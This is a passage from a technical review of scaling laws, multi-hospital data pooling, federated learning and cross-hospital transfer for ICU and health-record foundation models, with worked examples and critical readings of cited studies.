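L is the prediction loss (the average of −log probability over all tokens), N is the number of parameters, D is the number of tokens processed in training, and E is a floor that no amount of either can lower. The computing needed for training, C, is roughly 6 × N × D, so on a fixed budget a larger model gets fewer tokens. Substituting D = C/(6N) and minimising L gives the best choice of each:

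best N grows as C^(β/(α+β)), and best D grows as C^(α/(α+β))

The two exponents add up to 1 because N × D has to grow in step with C.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Scaling Laws for EHR Foundation Models*, were the first to look for a scaling law in health records. They used MIMIC-IV in the ETHOS coding, which gave them 217,466 training patients and about 268 million tokens. Half the patients have 308 tokens or fewer, but one has 217,971. The original ETHOS code joined all the records end to end, so a training sequence could run from one patient into the next. Zhang and colleagues instead kept each sequence within one patient's record.

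They then trained models of many sizes at each of several fixed computing budgets. For every budget, the loss formed a U shape when plotted against model size. Models too small could not represent the patterns in the records, and models too large used up the budget before processing enough tokens. The bottom of each U gave the best size for that budget. Across budgets, the best number of parameters grew as compute to the power 0.58, and the best number of tokens as compute to the power 0.44.

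Ten times the compute therefore requires about 3.8 times the parameters (10^0.58) and 2.8 times the tokens (10^0.44). The product is 10.5 instead of 10 because the two exponents were fitted separately. A hundred times the compute requires 14 times the parameters and nearly 8 times the tokens. A hospital can rent more computers, but it has a fixed number of past patients to supply those tokens.

### The plateau

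The best models within these budgets had 1 million to 9 million parameters. Zhang and colleagues also trained larger ones, from 28 million to 982 million, and stopped each when its loss on validation patients began to rise, a sign that the model was starting to memorise its training records. The larger models all ended with about the same loss. Accuracy levelled off too, as the results for predicting readmission within 30 days show:

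| Parameters | Distinct training tokens per parameter | AUROC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 268 | 0.679 | 0.390 |
| 3 million | 89 | 0.704 | 0.426 |
| 6 million | 45 | 0.716 | 0.462 |
| 9 million | 30 | 0.740 | 0.498 |
| 28 million | 10 | 0.742 | 0.502 |
| 56 million to 256 million | 5 to 1 | 0.739–0.747 | 0.498–0.502 |

Zhang and colleagues place the plateau at about 28 million parameters and attribute it to a shortage of data. According to their fitted law, models above that size need more than 10 billion tokens, about 37 times as many as the training set contains. Even with the validation and test patients included, the Boston hospital produced only 329 million tokens between 2008 and 2019. At that rate, producing 10 billion would take more than three centuries.

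There is good evidence that larger models stop helping when the amount of data is fixed, but the figure of 28 million parameters is much less certain. The table shows almost no gain after 9 million, and *Reinforcement Learning over Patient Trajectories for Clinical Reasoning in EHR Foundation Models* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites the same study as evidence that gains are limited beyond that size. In the paper's own experiments, however, a model with 56 million parameters predicted readmission slightly better than one with 9 million (0.749 against 0.739). Accuracy probably keeps rising beyond about 9 million parameters, but only slightly.

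The claim is based on only two clinical tasks, predicting readmission and death in the ICU, both with data from one hospital. The results for death are harder to use because the main text gives an AUROC rising from 0.68 to 0.75 for ICU death, but these figures match the readmission results in the appendix and so appear to be mislabelled. Readmission is an odd measure for intensive care, since it depends partly on how a hospital plans discharges and on the care available to patients at home.

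The risk estimates were also noisy because Zhang and colleagues, like Renc and colleagues, simulated only 20 futures per patient. In *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale*, Waxler, Blazek and colleagues (2025) found that accuracy kept improving up to about 64 futures. Such noise lowers every model's AUROC and could hide a small advantage of the larger models.

A subtler problem is that D counts all tokens processed, including repeats. Waxler and colleagues found that the best ratio was about 1,000 tokens per parameter, and they describe the earlier MIMIC-IV result as close to theirs. At that ratio, even a model with 1 million parameters needs a billion tokens, nearly four times the number of distinct tokens in the training set. The small models used to fit the law were therefore almost certainly trained on the same records several times. The exponents reflect this mixture of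 new and repeated data, and a hospital with enough data to avoid repeats might get different ones.

### Prediction loss and clinical accuracy

Zhang and colleagues found that models with lower loss also did better on both clinical tasks, and they recommend loss as a guide for developing models. Loss is easy to measure and requires no outcome labels. But it gives every token equal weight, so a model can reduce it by getting better at predicting routine blood tests, which is of little use to a doctor.

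*A Nationwide Japanese Medical Claims Foundation Model* (2026) reports that the loss kept falling as the model grew, while accuracy at predicting diseases and drugs levelled off at a different model size for each task. The data were insurance claims without vital signs or laboratory values, so these specific sizes do not apply to intensive care.

Gao, Rajamohan and colleagues (2026) found in *Scaling Recurrence-aware Foundation Models for Clinical Records via Next-Visit Prediction* that a model can score well by repeating diagnoses already in the record, because chronic conditions such as diabetes reappear at visit after visit. When they gave repeated diagnoses less weight in training, overall AUPRC tended to fall because the model was worse at predicting these repeats. But the model became more useful for early warning. Among patients whose heart attack it flagged at some point, the share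 flagged no later than the first recorded diagnosis nearly doubled.

A real gain in AUROC means only that the model ranks patients more accurately. Whether patients live longer as a result depends on how staff use the ranking, and none of the scaling studies tested that.

### Scaling on larger private records

Waxler and colleagues, most of whom work for the record-software company Epic, repeated the analysis on 118 million patients from 310 health systems. They had 151 billion tokens, more than 500 times as many as Zhang and colleagues. Accuracy on most of their clinical tasks was still rising at 1 billion parameters. This fits the explanation that a lack of data caused the plateau in Boston, since a similar type of model kept improving when it had more data.

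Hundreds of times more data can still bring only a modest gain on any one task. Their largest model predicted 30-day readmission with an AUROC of 0.770, against 0.747 for the best model in the Boston study. The comparison is rough because the patients and the exact definitions differ.

Sun, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Electronic Health Record Foundation Models for Population Health Management*, used records of more than 5 million patients in Taiwan and the United States. Li, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Training and Scaling Compute-Optimal Physiological Waveform Foundation Models*, went back to the Boston hospital but used raw monitor signals from MIMIC-III, such as heart tracings, instead of coded events. Their fitted laws are quite different:

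| Study | Distinct data | Parameters for ten times the compute | Data for ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 268 million tokens | 3.8 times | 2.8 times |
| Waxler and colleagues | 151 billion tokens | 3.3 times | 3.3 times |
| Sun and colleagues | 9.5 billion tokens | 2.2 times | 4.9 times |
| Li and colleagues | 398,204 hours of signals | 1.2 times | 8.2 times |

Power laws fit health records across the studies, but the best way to divide a budget between model size and data varies, so no single pair of exponents can serve as a rule for the field. The studies differ in the types of data they use and how much they repeat it. Li and colleagues trained one model on 36.3 million hours of signals by going through the same recordings about 91 times, so "data" in their law largely measures the number of passes.

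Gao and colleagues ran the experiment closest to a single hospital's situation, assuming a limited number of patients and unlimited computing. Their data covered 1.29 million patients of one New York health system, including outpatients. They trained more than 80 models, each until the loss on validation patients stopped improving, usually after 10 to 20 passes through the data. The best model size was 47 million parameters with 10% to 50% of the training patients and 144 million with all of them.

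Using the best model size for each amount of data, going from 10% of the patients to all of them raised the average AUROC for predicting seven diseases within five years from 0.723 to 0.752. On the full data, increasing the model size from 0.7 million to 2.8 million parameters raised the average from 0.706 to 0.748, but further increases helped very little. Past a modest model size, then, adding patients improves accuracy more than adding parameters. These diseases develop over years, and no one has published a comparable experiment for ICU outcomes on records this large.

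### Getting more from the same records

The simplest way to get more from a fixed dataset is to train on it repeatedly. Burkhart and colleagues compared one pass with five passes in three health systems, each training on its own ICU patients. The average AUROC over 12 outcomes rose from 0.787 to 0.810, although the five-pass training also differed in two other ways. Sun and colleagues pretrained on 100 million tokens of American data, repeated 60 times, and then predicted chronic diseases in American patients. The average AUROC was 0.910, compared with 0.884 without pretraining and 0.898 after pretraining on 6 billion different tokens from Taiwan. Repeating the local data worked better than using a much larger foreign dataset, though a mixture of the two did slightly better still (0.912).

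Repeating training data eventually does more harm than good. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) models this by adding an overfitting penalty to the scaling formula. Repeated tokens continue to reduce the data part of the loss, but the penalty grows more than proportionally with both the number of repeats and the ratio of model size to distinct data. This would explain why the largest models in Boston gained nothing from their extra capacity, and why the best model size in New York rose with the number of patients.

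Training directly on the outcome also helps. Xiao and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to ETHOS models pretrained on MIMIC-IV. The model simulated a patient's future and received a reward if the simulation correctly predicted whether the patient was readmitted. This raised the AUROC of the 9-million-parameter model from 0.739 to 0.752, matching a model six times its size without this training. Ordinary training on yes-or-no labels raised it to 0.749, so most of the gain seems to come from the labels rather than the training method.

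Li and colleagues' results are similar. Increasing the number of labelled patients from about 400 to 4,000 raised the average AUROC of their largest model by about 0.08. Increasing the pretraining data from 119,000 to 1.6 million hours, a slightly larger proportional change, raised it by about 0.04. Under their fitted law, increasing the model's size from 20 million to 720 million parameters raises AUROC by little more than 0.01. For a hospital with a fixed archive, labelling outcomes for more of its patients may be more useful than training a larger model.

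The size of the archive depends on what the hospital keeps and how researchers code it. Li and colleagues cut their signals into slices of a fifth of a second, which turns the 398,204 hours into about 7 billion tokens, 27 times as many as Zhang and colleagues got from the coded events. But neighbouring slices of a heart tracing are nearly identical, so each token adds far less new information than one from the coded events, and the slices come from the same limited set of patients.

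Coding can also impose a limit of its own. Han and colleagues add a term to the floor of the scaling law:

floor = E + κ(1 − ρ)^μ

where ρ is the share of the relevant information that survives the coding, and κ and μ are constants fitted to the data. When they deliberately coarsened text, the loss levelled off sooner, and it levelled off earlier still as they removed more information. The deciles in ETHOS coarsen laboratory results in a similar way. If the differences they erase matter for predicting death, a thousand times as many patients coded in the same way would not recover them.

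## Training on data from many hospitals

Once a hospital has used its whole archive, it can only get more real data from other hospitals. Those hospitals record the same things under different names and in different units. Researchers therefore start with **harmonisation**, which means mapping each hospital's variables, units and codes to a common format.

### One drug at two hospitals

Noradrenaline is a drug that raises blood pressure. Suppose two hospitals each give it to a patient who weighs 80 kg.

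| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Code in the record | NOREPI | 4471 |
| Rate in the record | 0.1 µg per kg per minute | 0.48 mg per hour |
| Common name | noradrenaline | noradrenaline |
| Common rate (µg per kg per minute) | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Hospital B's rate equals 480 µg per hour, or 8 µg per minute. Dividing by 80 kg gives 0.1 µg per kg per minute, so the two patients are getting the same dose. A model that matched the codes but ignored the units would treat B's dose as nearly five times A's. The conversion needs the patient's weight, which staff may not have recorded. Recorded doses can also differ because some hospitals use the weight of the drug's salt, which is about twice the weight of the active drug.

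Someone has to write rules like these for every variable in every database. Jagd and colleagues used a benchmark built on ricu, an open-source program that stores such rules for public ICU databases. Their common format has one value per hour and 52 variables, which were chosen because the databases generally record them. None of the 52 is a drug, but the dataset Burger and colleagues described in 2024 includes treatments. Charité, the Berlin university hospital, has software that maps seven public databases with 469,822 admissions to 136 variables.

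American academic hospitals have developed the Common Longitudinal ICU data Format (CLIF), and experts at each hospital map its records to the format. PhysioNet published a version of MIMIC-IV in CLIF in March 2026. Programs can also learn the mapping, but Burkhart and colleagues warn that these mappings can be much worse than those made by experts.

After harmonisation, a lactate of 4.0 represents the same concentration at every hospital. Hospitals can still differ in which patients they admit, when their doctors order the test and how those doctors respond to the result.

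### More patients, but less similar ones

Adding another hospital's patients reduces the error from a small sample, but it also pulls the model towards patterns that may not hold at the target hospital, where the model will be used. To see both effects, suppose 10% of patients at the target hospital die, and researchers estimate this rate by pooling its stays with 4,500 from elsewhere.

| Data used | Typical error of the estimate (percentage points) |
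|---|---|
| 1,500 stays at the target hospital | 0.77 |
| The same, plus 4,500 from a hospital where 10.5% die | 0.54 |
| The same, plus 4,500 from a hospital where 12% die | 1.56 |
| 15,000 stays at the target hospital | 0.24 |
| The same, plus 4,500 from a hospital where 10.5% die | 0.24 |

When the target hospital has 1,500 stays of its own, adding data from a similar hospital helps, but adding data from a less similar one hurts. When it has 15,000 stays, even the similar hospital's data no longer helps, because the small bias it introduces cancels out the benefit of a larger sample. A risk model learns many relationships at once, and outside data may improve some of them and distort others.

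Shen, Raji and Chen (2024), in *The Data Addition Dilemma*, gave this trade-off its name and a general form. If n₁ stays come from the target hospital and n₂ from another, with n in total, then

distance of the mixture from the target ≤ (n₁/n) × distance of the first source + (n₂/n) × distance of the second source

This holds for a broad family of statistical distances. As n₂ grows, the upper limit approaches the distance of the second hospital. Earlier theory links a larger distance to a higher upper limit on a model's error. The error itself may not rise with that limit, so the theory explains how extra data could do harm but cannot predict when it will.

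### Adding one hospital to another

Shen and colleagues tested the idea on the 12 eICU hospitals that had more than 2,000 suitable stays. They took 1,500 stays from each for training and 400 for testing, and predicted death from the first 24 hours of data. They trained more than 28,000 models, using logistic regression, boosted trees and a recurrent network.

Models trained at a different hospital usually did worse than models trained at the target hospital. One exception was hospital 73, where logistic regression trained on hospital 199's patients had an AUROC 0.06 higher than the same method trained on hospital 73's own. At hospital 338, training on hospital 199's patients lowered the AUROC by 0.04. Hospital 73's death rate of 1.9% probably explains its result, because its 1,500 training stays would contain only about 28 deaths, compared with 75 to 150 at a hospital where 5% to 10% of patients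 die. Its test set would contain only about eight deaths, so the 0.06 difference is also very uncertain.

Combining data from two hospitals gave equally mixed results. Adding hospital 443's patients raised the AUROC by 0.08 at hospital 243 and lowered it by 0.01 at hospital 420. Outside hospitals whose patients made good training data on their own also tended to be good additions (correlation of 0.47).

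A hospital looking for partners would like to know this before it trains a model on each candidate's data. Shen and colleagues proposed a similarity score that requires only a simple classifier:

1. Take stays from the target hospital and from a candidate.
2. Fit a logistic regression that estimates, from the measurements and the outcome, the probability that a stay came from the candidate.
3. Average this probability over the candidate's stays.

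The average is around 0.5 if the classifier cannot tell the hospitals apart and close to 1 if it can do so easily. Shen and colleagues left missing values unfilled, so differences in recording habits can also affect the score.

The correlation between this score and the change in AUROC when a model moved between hospitals was −0.30. Across all the pairs, that is clearly stronger than chance would produce, but the score accounts for only about 9% of the variation in AUROC change. Differences in age, sex, race and death rates showed no significant correlation with that change.

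The main test of the score was to add three whole hospitals to the target's data. For hospital 199, logistic regression gave these results:

| Training data | AUROC at hospital 199 |
|---|---|
| Hospital 199 alone | 0.842 |
| Plus the three most similar hospitals | 0.855 |
| Plus a mixture of all the other hospitals | 0.842 |
| Plus the three least similar hospitals | 0.826 |

(The paper has "worst" beside the 0.855 where it should have "best", as the rest of the passage makes clear.) The three additions were the same size, so the differences come from which patients were added.

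These differences are small for a test set of 400 patients. If 30 of them died, the standard error of a single AUROC is about 0.045, more than three times the gain of 0.013. The gain is less uncertain than a single AUROC because every model scored the same patients, so an easy test set would raise all the results together. Shen and colleagues also averaged each result over 25 combinations of model and data split. But hospital 199 has only about 2,500 stays, so the splits reuse many of the same patients, and averaging can't remove the chance variation in which patients the hospital treated.

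The ranking may also reflect the number of deaths at each hospital, not just similarity. Hospital 73, which had very few deaths, was among the three least similar hospitals in both cases that Shen and colleagues detail. Its data would add little even if its patients were a perfect match. In one of those cases, hospital 443, the recurrent network improved slightly even with data from the three least similar hospitals, perhaps because networks need more data than logistic regression does.

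### Adding patients from one group

Shen and colleagues found that outside data had no consistent effect on patients who are rare in a hospital's own records, though hospitals often hope it will help them. At hospital 443, adding data from the three most similar hospitals raised accuracy in the worst-served group from 0.583 to 0.833. At hospital 199, the same strategy lowered it from 0.750 to 0.500. Only 42 of hospital 199's 2,529 stays belong to Black patients and 3 to Asian patients, and in a group of four, one more wrong prediction could cause a fall of that size.

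Tan and colleagues studied the question in the same 12 hospitals. They trained models on 1,000 stays, then added either 1,000 stays from another hospital or only that hospital's patients from one ethnic group. At hospital 458, every added hospital raised accuracy overall and for White and Black patients, but nearly all lowered it for patients recorded as "Other".

They then tried three rules for choosing the source:

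- Choose the hospital where the group makes up the largest share of patients.
- Choose the hospital with the most patients from the group.
- Choose the hospital whose patients from the group are most similar to the target's, using the score from the earlier study.

None of them reliably predicted which source would help the group. Data from more Black patients at a hospital with different admissions and treatments may give a model little information about Black patients at the target hospital, and may even make its estimate of their death rate less accurate.

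Tan and colleagues therefore looked at death rates. They define mean discrepancy as the difference between the share of a group that the model predicts will die and the share that does. Suppose 10 of 100 patients die and the model flags 25. At least 15 flags must be wrong, so accuracy cannot exceed 85%. In general,

accuracy ≤ 1 − mean discrepancy

Adding data that reduced the discrepancy in a minority group also tended to raise accuracy for that group, partly because of the formula used. This is little help in choosing a partner, because to calculate the discrepancy, the hospital must train a model with each candidate's data and test it on patients from the group whose outcomes are known. It could then measure accuracy directly. Accuracy is a weak measure for rare outcomes, since a model that flagged nobody would be right for 90 of the 100 patients.

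Recalibrating the model afterwards did not solve the problem. Tan and colleagues adjusted the predicted risks using 200 extra patients, and they recommend combining this step with a careful choice of source. Their averages support that advice for White patients but much less for the others:

| Change in accuracy (percentage points) | Black | Other | White |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best source | +4.2 | +6.1 | +2.3 |
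| Best source, recalibrated | +3.4 | +8.7 | +2.8 |
| Worst source | −4.1 | −3.4 | −3.4 |
| Worst source, recalibrated | −5.9 | −13.0 | +1.2 |

A likely reason is that most of the 200 patients were White, so the adjustment fitted them best. The best sources may also look better than they are, because the highest of many noisy results is partly due to luck.

Tan and colleagues repeated the test within MIMIC-IV, treating emergency, urgent and elective admissions as separate sources. Adding emergency admissions to the urgent ones lowered accuracy for Black patients by 4.2 points, but the urgent admissions included only 17 Black patients. Adding more emergency admissions to the emergency training data lowered accuracy by 1.0 point for Black patients and raised it by 0.8 points for White patients. This second result is more reliable because it is based on 2,155 Black emergency patients, and it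 shows that adding data from the same source can leave one group slightly worse off.

### Pretraining on other hospitals' records

The studies so far pooled the records from all hospitals and trained once, so the outside patients had the same influence on the model as the target hospital's own. With a foundation model, researchers can instead pretrain on outside records and then fine-tune on the target hospital's patients. One motive for this work is that early-warning networks tend to become less reliable at new hospitals. In *From Single-Hospital to Multi-Centre Applications*, Rockenschaub, Hilbert and colleagues tried to reduce this problem by training on data from several sources.

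Jagd and colleagues built an openly available foundation model on the Bi-Axial Transformer. This network keeps the hourly grid and applies attention along both its rows and its columns. Each lactate value can draw on the patient's earlier and later lactate values in the same row, and on the blood pressure and other variables at the same hour in the same column. The inputs include flags for missing values.

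In pretraining, the network saw at least 12 hours of a stay and predicted every variable for the next two hours. The training program counted errors only where staff had really taken a measurement, so the network did not learn to reproduce filled-in values. Jagd and colleagues pretrained it on two databases and then trained it to predict death on samples of a third. They also removed from MIMIC-III every patient who appears in MIMIC-IV. The table gives the gain over the same network trained from scratch on the same samples:

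| Gain in AUPRC | 1,000 stays | 5,000 stays | 9,000 stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III | +0.086 | +0.056 | +0.065 |
| MIMIC-IV | +0.029 | +0.031 | +0.003 |
| eICU | +0.075 | +0.038 | +0.036 |

With 1,000 MIMIC-III stays, the pretrained network reached an AUPRC of 0.362. Without pretraining, it needed 5,000 stays to match that.

This is good evidence that outside records can replace some local ones, but weaker evidence for the value of using many hospitals. Both MIMIC databases come from the same Boston hospital, so the model tested on MIMIC-III had already been trained on later patients from that hospital. The model tested on eICU had been pretrained only on the Boston data, so its gain of 0.036 to 0.075 came from pretraining on one other hospital.

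### ICareFM

The largest attempt at pooling is ICareFM, which Burger, Chopard and colleagues trained on harmonised records from the United States, several European countries and China (*A Foundation Model for Intensive Care*, 2026). They report a total of 650,000 stays and more than a billion measurements. The stays add up to over 4,000 patient years, or about 54 hours each.

ICareFM learns by time-to-event prediction. In general, a model of this kind estimates how long it will take until something happens, such as a fall in blood pressure. Suppose that for each coming hour it gives Eva a 2% chance that her mean blood pressure will drop below 65 mmHg, if it has not done so already. The chance of a drop within t hours is

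1 − 0.98^t

which is 15% for 8 hours and 38% for 24. One set of hourly probabilities thus answers questions about any time window. If Eva leaves the ICU after five hours without a drop, her stay still counts in training, because the model receives credit for the probability it gave to five hours without one (0.98⁵, or 90%). A model trained on yes-or-no labels for a 24-hour window would have to discard her stay or guess the outcome.

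The events come directly from the measurements, so nobody has to label them. According to a comparison in *One Loss to Rule Them All*, ICareFM's training accounts for how an event's timing depends on its value but leaves out events without a numerical value.

*A Foundation Model for Intensive Care* reports that ICareFM consistently outperformed conventional models and other recent foundation models, including at hospitals that supplied no training data. It could also make predictions for tasks it had not been trained on.

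CAIM (2026), a medical AI centre in Vienna, published the abstract of an August talk by Moritz Fuchs, one of ICareFM's creators. In a later evaluation, Fuchs and colleagues tested the model on seven prediction tasks at Robert Bosch Hospital in Stuttgart. They asked how many labelled local patients a hospital would need to train its own model to the same accuracy, a number they call local patient equivalence. After adaptation in stages, ICareFM outperformed local models trained on more than 60,000 stays.

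If that holds elsewhere, few hospitals would have enough data to do better by training only on their own records, since 60,000 stays is about two-thirds of the current MIMIC-IV. The result comes from one hospital and from a team that includes the model's creators. It also applies to an adapted model, so it does not show how ICareFM would perform if a hospital used it without adapting it.

### Federated averaging

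All these projects copied records into one place, which privacy law and hospital policy often prevent. **Federated learning** is joint training in which hospitals exchange model updates and keep patient records on site. The standard method, federated averaging, works like this:

1. A central server sends every hospital the same network with the same starting parameters.
2. Each hospital trains its copy on its own patients for a set time.
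3. Each hospital sends its new parameters back to the server.
4. The server averages them, giving more weight to hospitals with more patients.
5. The server sends the average to every hospital, and the next round begins.

For K hospitals, with n_k patients at hospital k and n in total, the average for each parameter w is

new w = (n₁/n) × w₁ + (n₂/n) × w₂ + … + (n_K/n) × w_K

Suppose that after the first round a parameter is 0.20 at a hospital with 22,000 patients, 0.50 at one with 65,756 and 0.40 at one with 34,495. The server sets it to 0.42 at every hospital, the average weighted by number of patients. Averaging works best when the hospitals' copies of the model are still similar, so training for longer between rounds reduces communication but can lower accuracy. Patient records never leave the hospitals, although the parameters may still contain some information about them.

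### Three American health systems

Burkhart and colleagues compared local, pooled and federated training on 122,251 ICU hospitalisations: 22,000 from the University of Chicago, 65,756 from Northwestern Medicine and 34,495 from the Boston hospital behind MIMIC-IV. The patients differ considerably; for example, 55% are Black at the University of Chicago, compared with 12% at Northwestern and 7% in Boston. Experts had mapped all the records to CLIF.

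The researchers trained generative event models with 77 million parameters. They then used the models' internal vectors after the first 24 hours of each record as inputs to logistic regressions that predicted 12 later outcomes, such as death, ventilation and dialysis.

| Mean AUROC over 12 outcomes | Generative event model (5 passes) | Boosted trees |
|---|---|---|
| Trained and tested at the same site | 0.810 | 0.793 |
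| Trained at one site, tested at another | 0.785 | 0.715 |
| Trained on all three sites together | 0.816 | 0.795 |

Pooling gave the Chicago model more than five times as much training data, yet its AUROC rose by only 0.004. The gain was 0.009 at Northwestern and 0.003 in Boston. All three gains are positive, but each is smaller than the margin of error of about 0.01 for a single site. Boosted trees gained 0.002 on average and got slightly worse in Chicago and Boston.

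When models were moved to another site, performance fell by 0.025 for the generative model and 0.079 for boosted trees. The comparison may unfairly favour the generative model. Burkhart and colleagues fitted the logistic regressions "on the training subset of each dataset", which could mean that the transferred networks got labelled patients from the new site, while the transferred trees got none. If so, part of the difference comes from those labels and the rest from the network's more general summary of a patient.

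For the federated test, every model went through its training data only once:

| Training (one pass) | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Each site alone | 0.787 |
| Federated averaging, 1 round | 0.767 |
| Federated averaging, 5 rounds | 0.779 |
| Federated averaging, 10 rounds | 0.781 |
| Federated averaging, 50 rounds | 0.781 |
| All records pooled | 0.800 |

Federated averaging scored within 0.02 of training on pooled data and needed only 5 to 10 rounds of exchange, few enough for hospitals to manage. But it did no better than training at each site alone. A variant that carries over part of the previous round's change did about as well as plain averaging. FedAdam, a variant that adapts the size of each update, scored 0.13 to 0.17 below pooled training, so the choice of method can matter far more than the number of rounds.

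The pooled model's advantage in this table comes partly from more training, because one pass through three archives takes more steps than one pass through a single archive. Sites gained more from training for five passes on their own records (0.023) than from adding records from the other two health systems (0.013).

Outside data helped much more when local data were scarce. Burkhart and colleagues trained local models on samples of increasing size and compared them with a federated model trained at the other two sites. The federated model generally performed better at the smallest sample sizes. Local models caught up at roughly 3,000 examples, although this point varied by site and measure. Matching the federated model's AUPRC sometimes took more data than matching its AUROC.

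### How much data the hospital already has

Most of these results fit the death-rate calculation, in which a partner's data help a hospital with 1,500 stays but not one with 15,000. The pretrained Bi-Axial Transformer usually had its largest advantage at 1,000 local stays. Burkhart's sites, with about 15,000 to 46,000 training stays each, gained almost nothing from pooling.

Each hospital in Shen's study had only 1,500 training stays, yet adding records from some other hospitals still seemed to make its model worse. This may be because of the order of training. When a hospital mixes all the records and trains once, its 1,500 stays are outnumbered by 4,500 from elsewhere. If it instead pretrains on the outside records and finishes on its own, the last stage can correct patterns that do not apply there. The choice of partners therefore matters more for simple models such as logistic regression,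 which researchers usually train in a single stage.

ICareFM is the real exception, because it outperformed local models trained on 60,000 stays. It drew on far more hospitals than the three in Burkhart's study, which may make it harder for the model to rely on any one hospital's practices. Its training task may matter just as much. To predict the next coded event, a model has to learn when nurses chart and which tests doctors order, and these differ between hospitals. It can rely more on the patient's physiology if the task is to predict when blood pressure will fall. Burkhart and colleagues suggest looking for training tasks that separate shared physiology from local patterns of care.

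The Stuttgart model was also adapted locally, and it is unclear how strong the local models it beat were. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to train both kinds of model on the same hospitals, first a few and then many, while holding the total number of patients constant. ICareFM's harmonised data would suit this experiment well, but Burger and colleagues were still preparing them for release as of their latest project update, in April 2026.

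## Moving a model to a new hospital

Few hospitals can build every model they want, so many will use one trained elsewhere. Its accuracy at the new site is hard to predict. Johnson, Pollard and Naumann (2018), in *Generalizability of predictive models for intensive care unit patients*, trained a logistic regression to predict death on data from half of 46 eICU hospitals and tested it at each of the others. The AUROC ranged from 0.688 to 0.933, and actual deaths ranged from 56% to 143% of the number the model predicted. Some of this spread is due to chance, because a hospital with 500 stays may have only 40 deaths. But newer models lose accuracy too, as both kinds of model did in Burkhart's three health systems.

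### Causes of lost accuracy

The new hospital may treat different kinds of patients. *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* (Londschien, Burger and colleagues, 2025) combines nine ICU databases with 400,000 patients. One database, from Zigong in China, covers only patients with suspected infection, so a sepsis model that has mainly learned to tell infected patients from uninfected ones would be of little use there. Age also matters, since a heart rate of 140 is normal in a baby but alarming in a 70-year-old.

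Outcome rates also differ. Tan, Froese and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the generalisability of LiSep LSTM for early prediction of septic shock*, moved a recurrent network between MIMIC-III and AmsterdamUMCdb. The network predicts septic shock, in which sepsis lowers blood pressure so far that fluids do not restore it. Under the same definition, the share of positive hours was 16 times as high in Boston as in Amsterdam:

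| | Tested in Boston | Tested in Amsterdam |
|---|---|---|
| Share of hours labelled positive | 8.82% | 0.55% |
| AUROC, trained at the same hospital | 0.83 | 0.885 |
| AUROC, trained at the other hospital | 0.595 | 0.765 |
| AUROC, trained on both | 0.746 | 0.844 |
| Positive predictive value, trained at the same hospital | 17.2% | 2.1% |
| Positive predictive value, trained at the other hospital | 12.9% | 1.3% |

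When the Boston model was applied to Amsterdam data, its positive predictive value fell from 17.2% to 1.3%. Even a model trained in Amsterdam reached only 2.1%, so most of the fall is because septic shock is rare in the Dutch data. Record-keeping may partly explain that rarity, because the definition of septic shock relies on diagnosis codes and on notes that mention sepsis.

In Amsterdam, the Boston model had an AUROC of 0.765, compared with 0.885 for the local model. The rarity of the outcome does not explain this gap, because AUROC does not depend on how common the outcome is. The Boston model's predicted risks were also badly calibrated. Its Brier score, the mean squared difference between predicted risk and outcome, was 0.146, far higher than the 0.0055 it would have scored by predicting a risk of 0.55% for every hour. Tan, Froese and colleagues also chose a new alarm threshold for each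 test, which a hospital cannot do until it has its own outcome data.

Differences in how often the hospitals ran tests probably account for some of the lost AUROC. Blood urea nitrogen, a measure of kidney function, was missing from 0.5% of the Boston data and 86.5% of the Amsterdam data. To see which variables the network relied on, the researchers shuffled the values of one variable at a time and measured the drop in AUROC. Laboratory results mattered a lot at the hospital that supplied the training data, but much less at the other one. Heart rate, breathing rate, oxygen saturation and level of consciousness kept more of their importance.

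Treatment habits have a similar effect. Londschien and colleagues give the example of drugs that raise blood pressure, which are associated with death because doctors give them to the sickest patients. The drugs work the same way everywhere, but the strength of that association depends on how sick a patient has to be before local doctors prescribe them.

Devices and software affect the recorded values. A four-minute fall in blood pressure shows up in HiRID's two-minute data but may be missing from an hourly chart. *Evaluating deep learning sepsis prediction models in ICUs under distribution shift* (Tranchellini, Farag and colleagues, 2026) reports that values for immature white blood cells ran from 0 to 100% in one of its databases and from 0 to 10% in the others. The researchers suspect that laboratories report the test differently.

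A model can also lose accuracy at the hospital where it was trained. In 2008 the Boston hospital replaced its ICU record system, Philips CareVue, with iMDsoft MetaVision. Londschien and colleagues treat the records from before and after the change as two separate databases. Hospitals therefore need to keep monitoring a model after launch, even one they built themselves.

### Five strategies compared

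Tranchellini and colleagues ran the most systematic comparison of ways to recover lost accuracy. They predicted sepsis six hours before its onset in 216,536 adult stays: 123,413 from eICU, 63,425 from MIMIC-IV and 29,698 from HiRID. About 5% of the patients developed sepsis.

After harmonisation, 18 to 29 of the 48 time-varying measurements still had significantly different means, variances, minimums and maximums, depending on which two databases were compared. The two American databases had the most such differences, but they are also the largest, so a statistical test can detect trivial differences between them. Only 7 measurements showed a medium or large difference between those two, compared with 16 to 18 between HiRID and each American database.

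The researchers then compared these strategies, counting fine-tuning and retraining as two versions of one:

| Strategy | What the new hospital does | What it needs from the source hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | Uses the model unchanged | The model |
| Fine-tuning | Updates only the final layers on local patients | The model |
| Retraining | Starts from the model and updates every layer on local patients | The model |
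| Target training | Trains a new model on local patients only | Nothing |
| Domain adaptation | Trains on both hospitals' patients and makes their internal vectors similar | Patient records |
| Fusion | Pools both hospitals' patients and trains once | Patient records |

Domain adaptation minimises

source error + local error + λ × distance between the two hospitals' internal vectors

A network that represents patients from both hospitals in the same way should be able to apply what it learned at one to the other. The researchers tried two measures of the distance between the hospitals' patient vectors. MMD compares the whole distributions of the vectors, while CORAL compares only how the numbers in the vectors vary together. The weight λ sets how strongly training pushes the two hospitals' vectors together.

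Tranchellini and colleagues tested three kinds of neural network and four moves: from HiRID to each American database and back. They did not test moves between MIMIC-IV and eICU because they could not rule out an overlap in patients. For each move they used between 5% and 100% of the new site's training data, then grouped the results by number of local stays:

| Local stays | Best strategy on average |
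|---|---|
| None | Generalisation is the only option (AUROC 0.60 to 0.69) |
| Up to 8,000 | Retraining, followed by fusion |
| 8,000 to 32,000 | Domain adaptation |
| More than 32,000 | Fusion on AUROC, target training on AUPRC |

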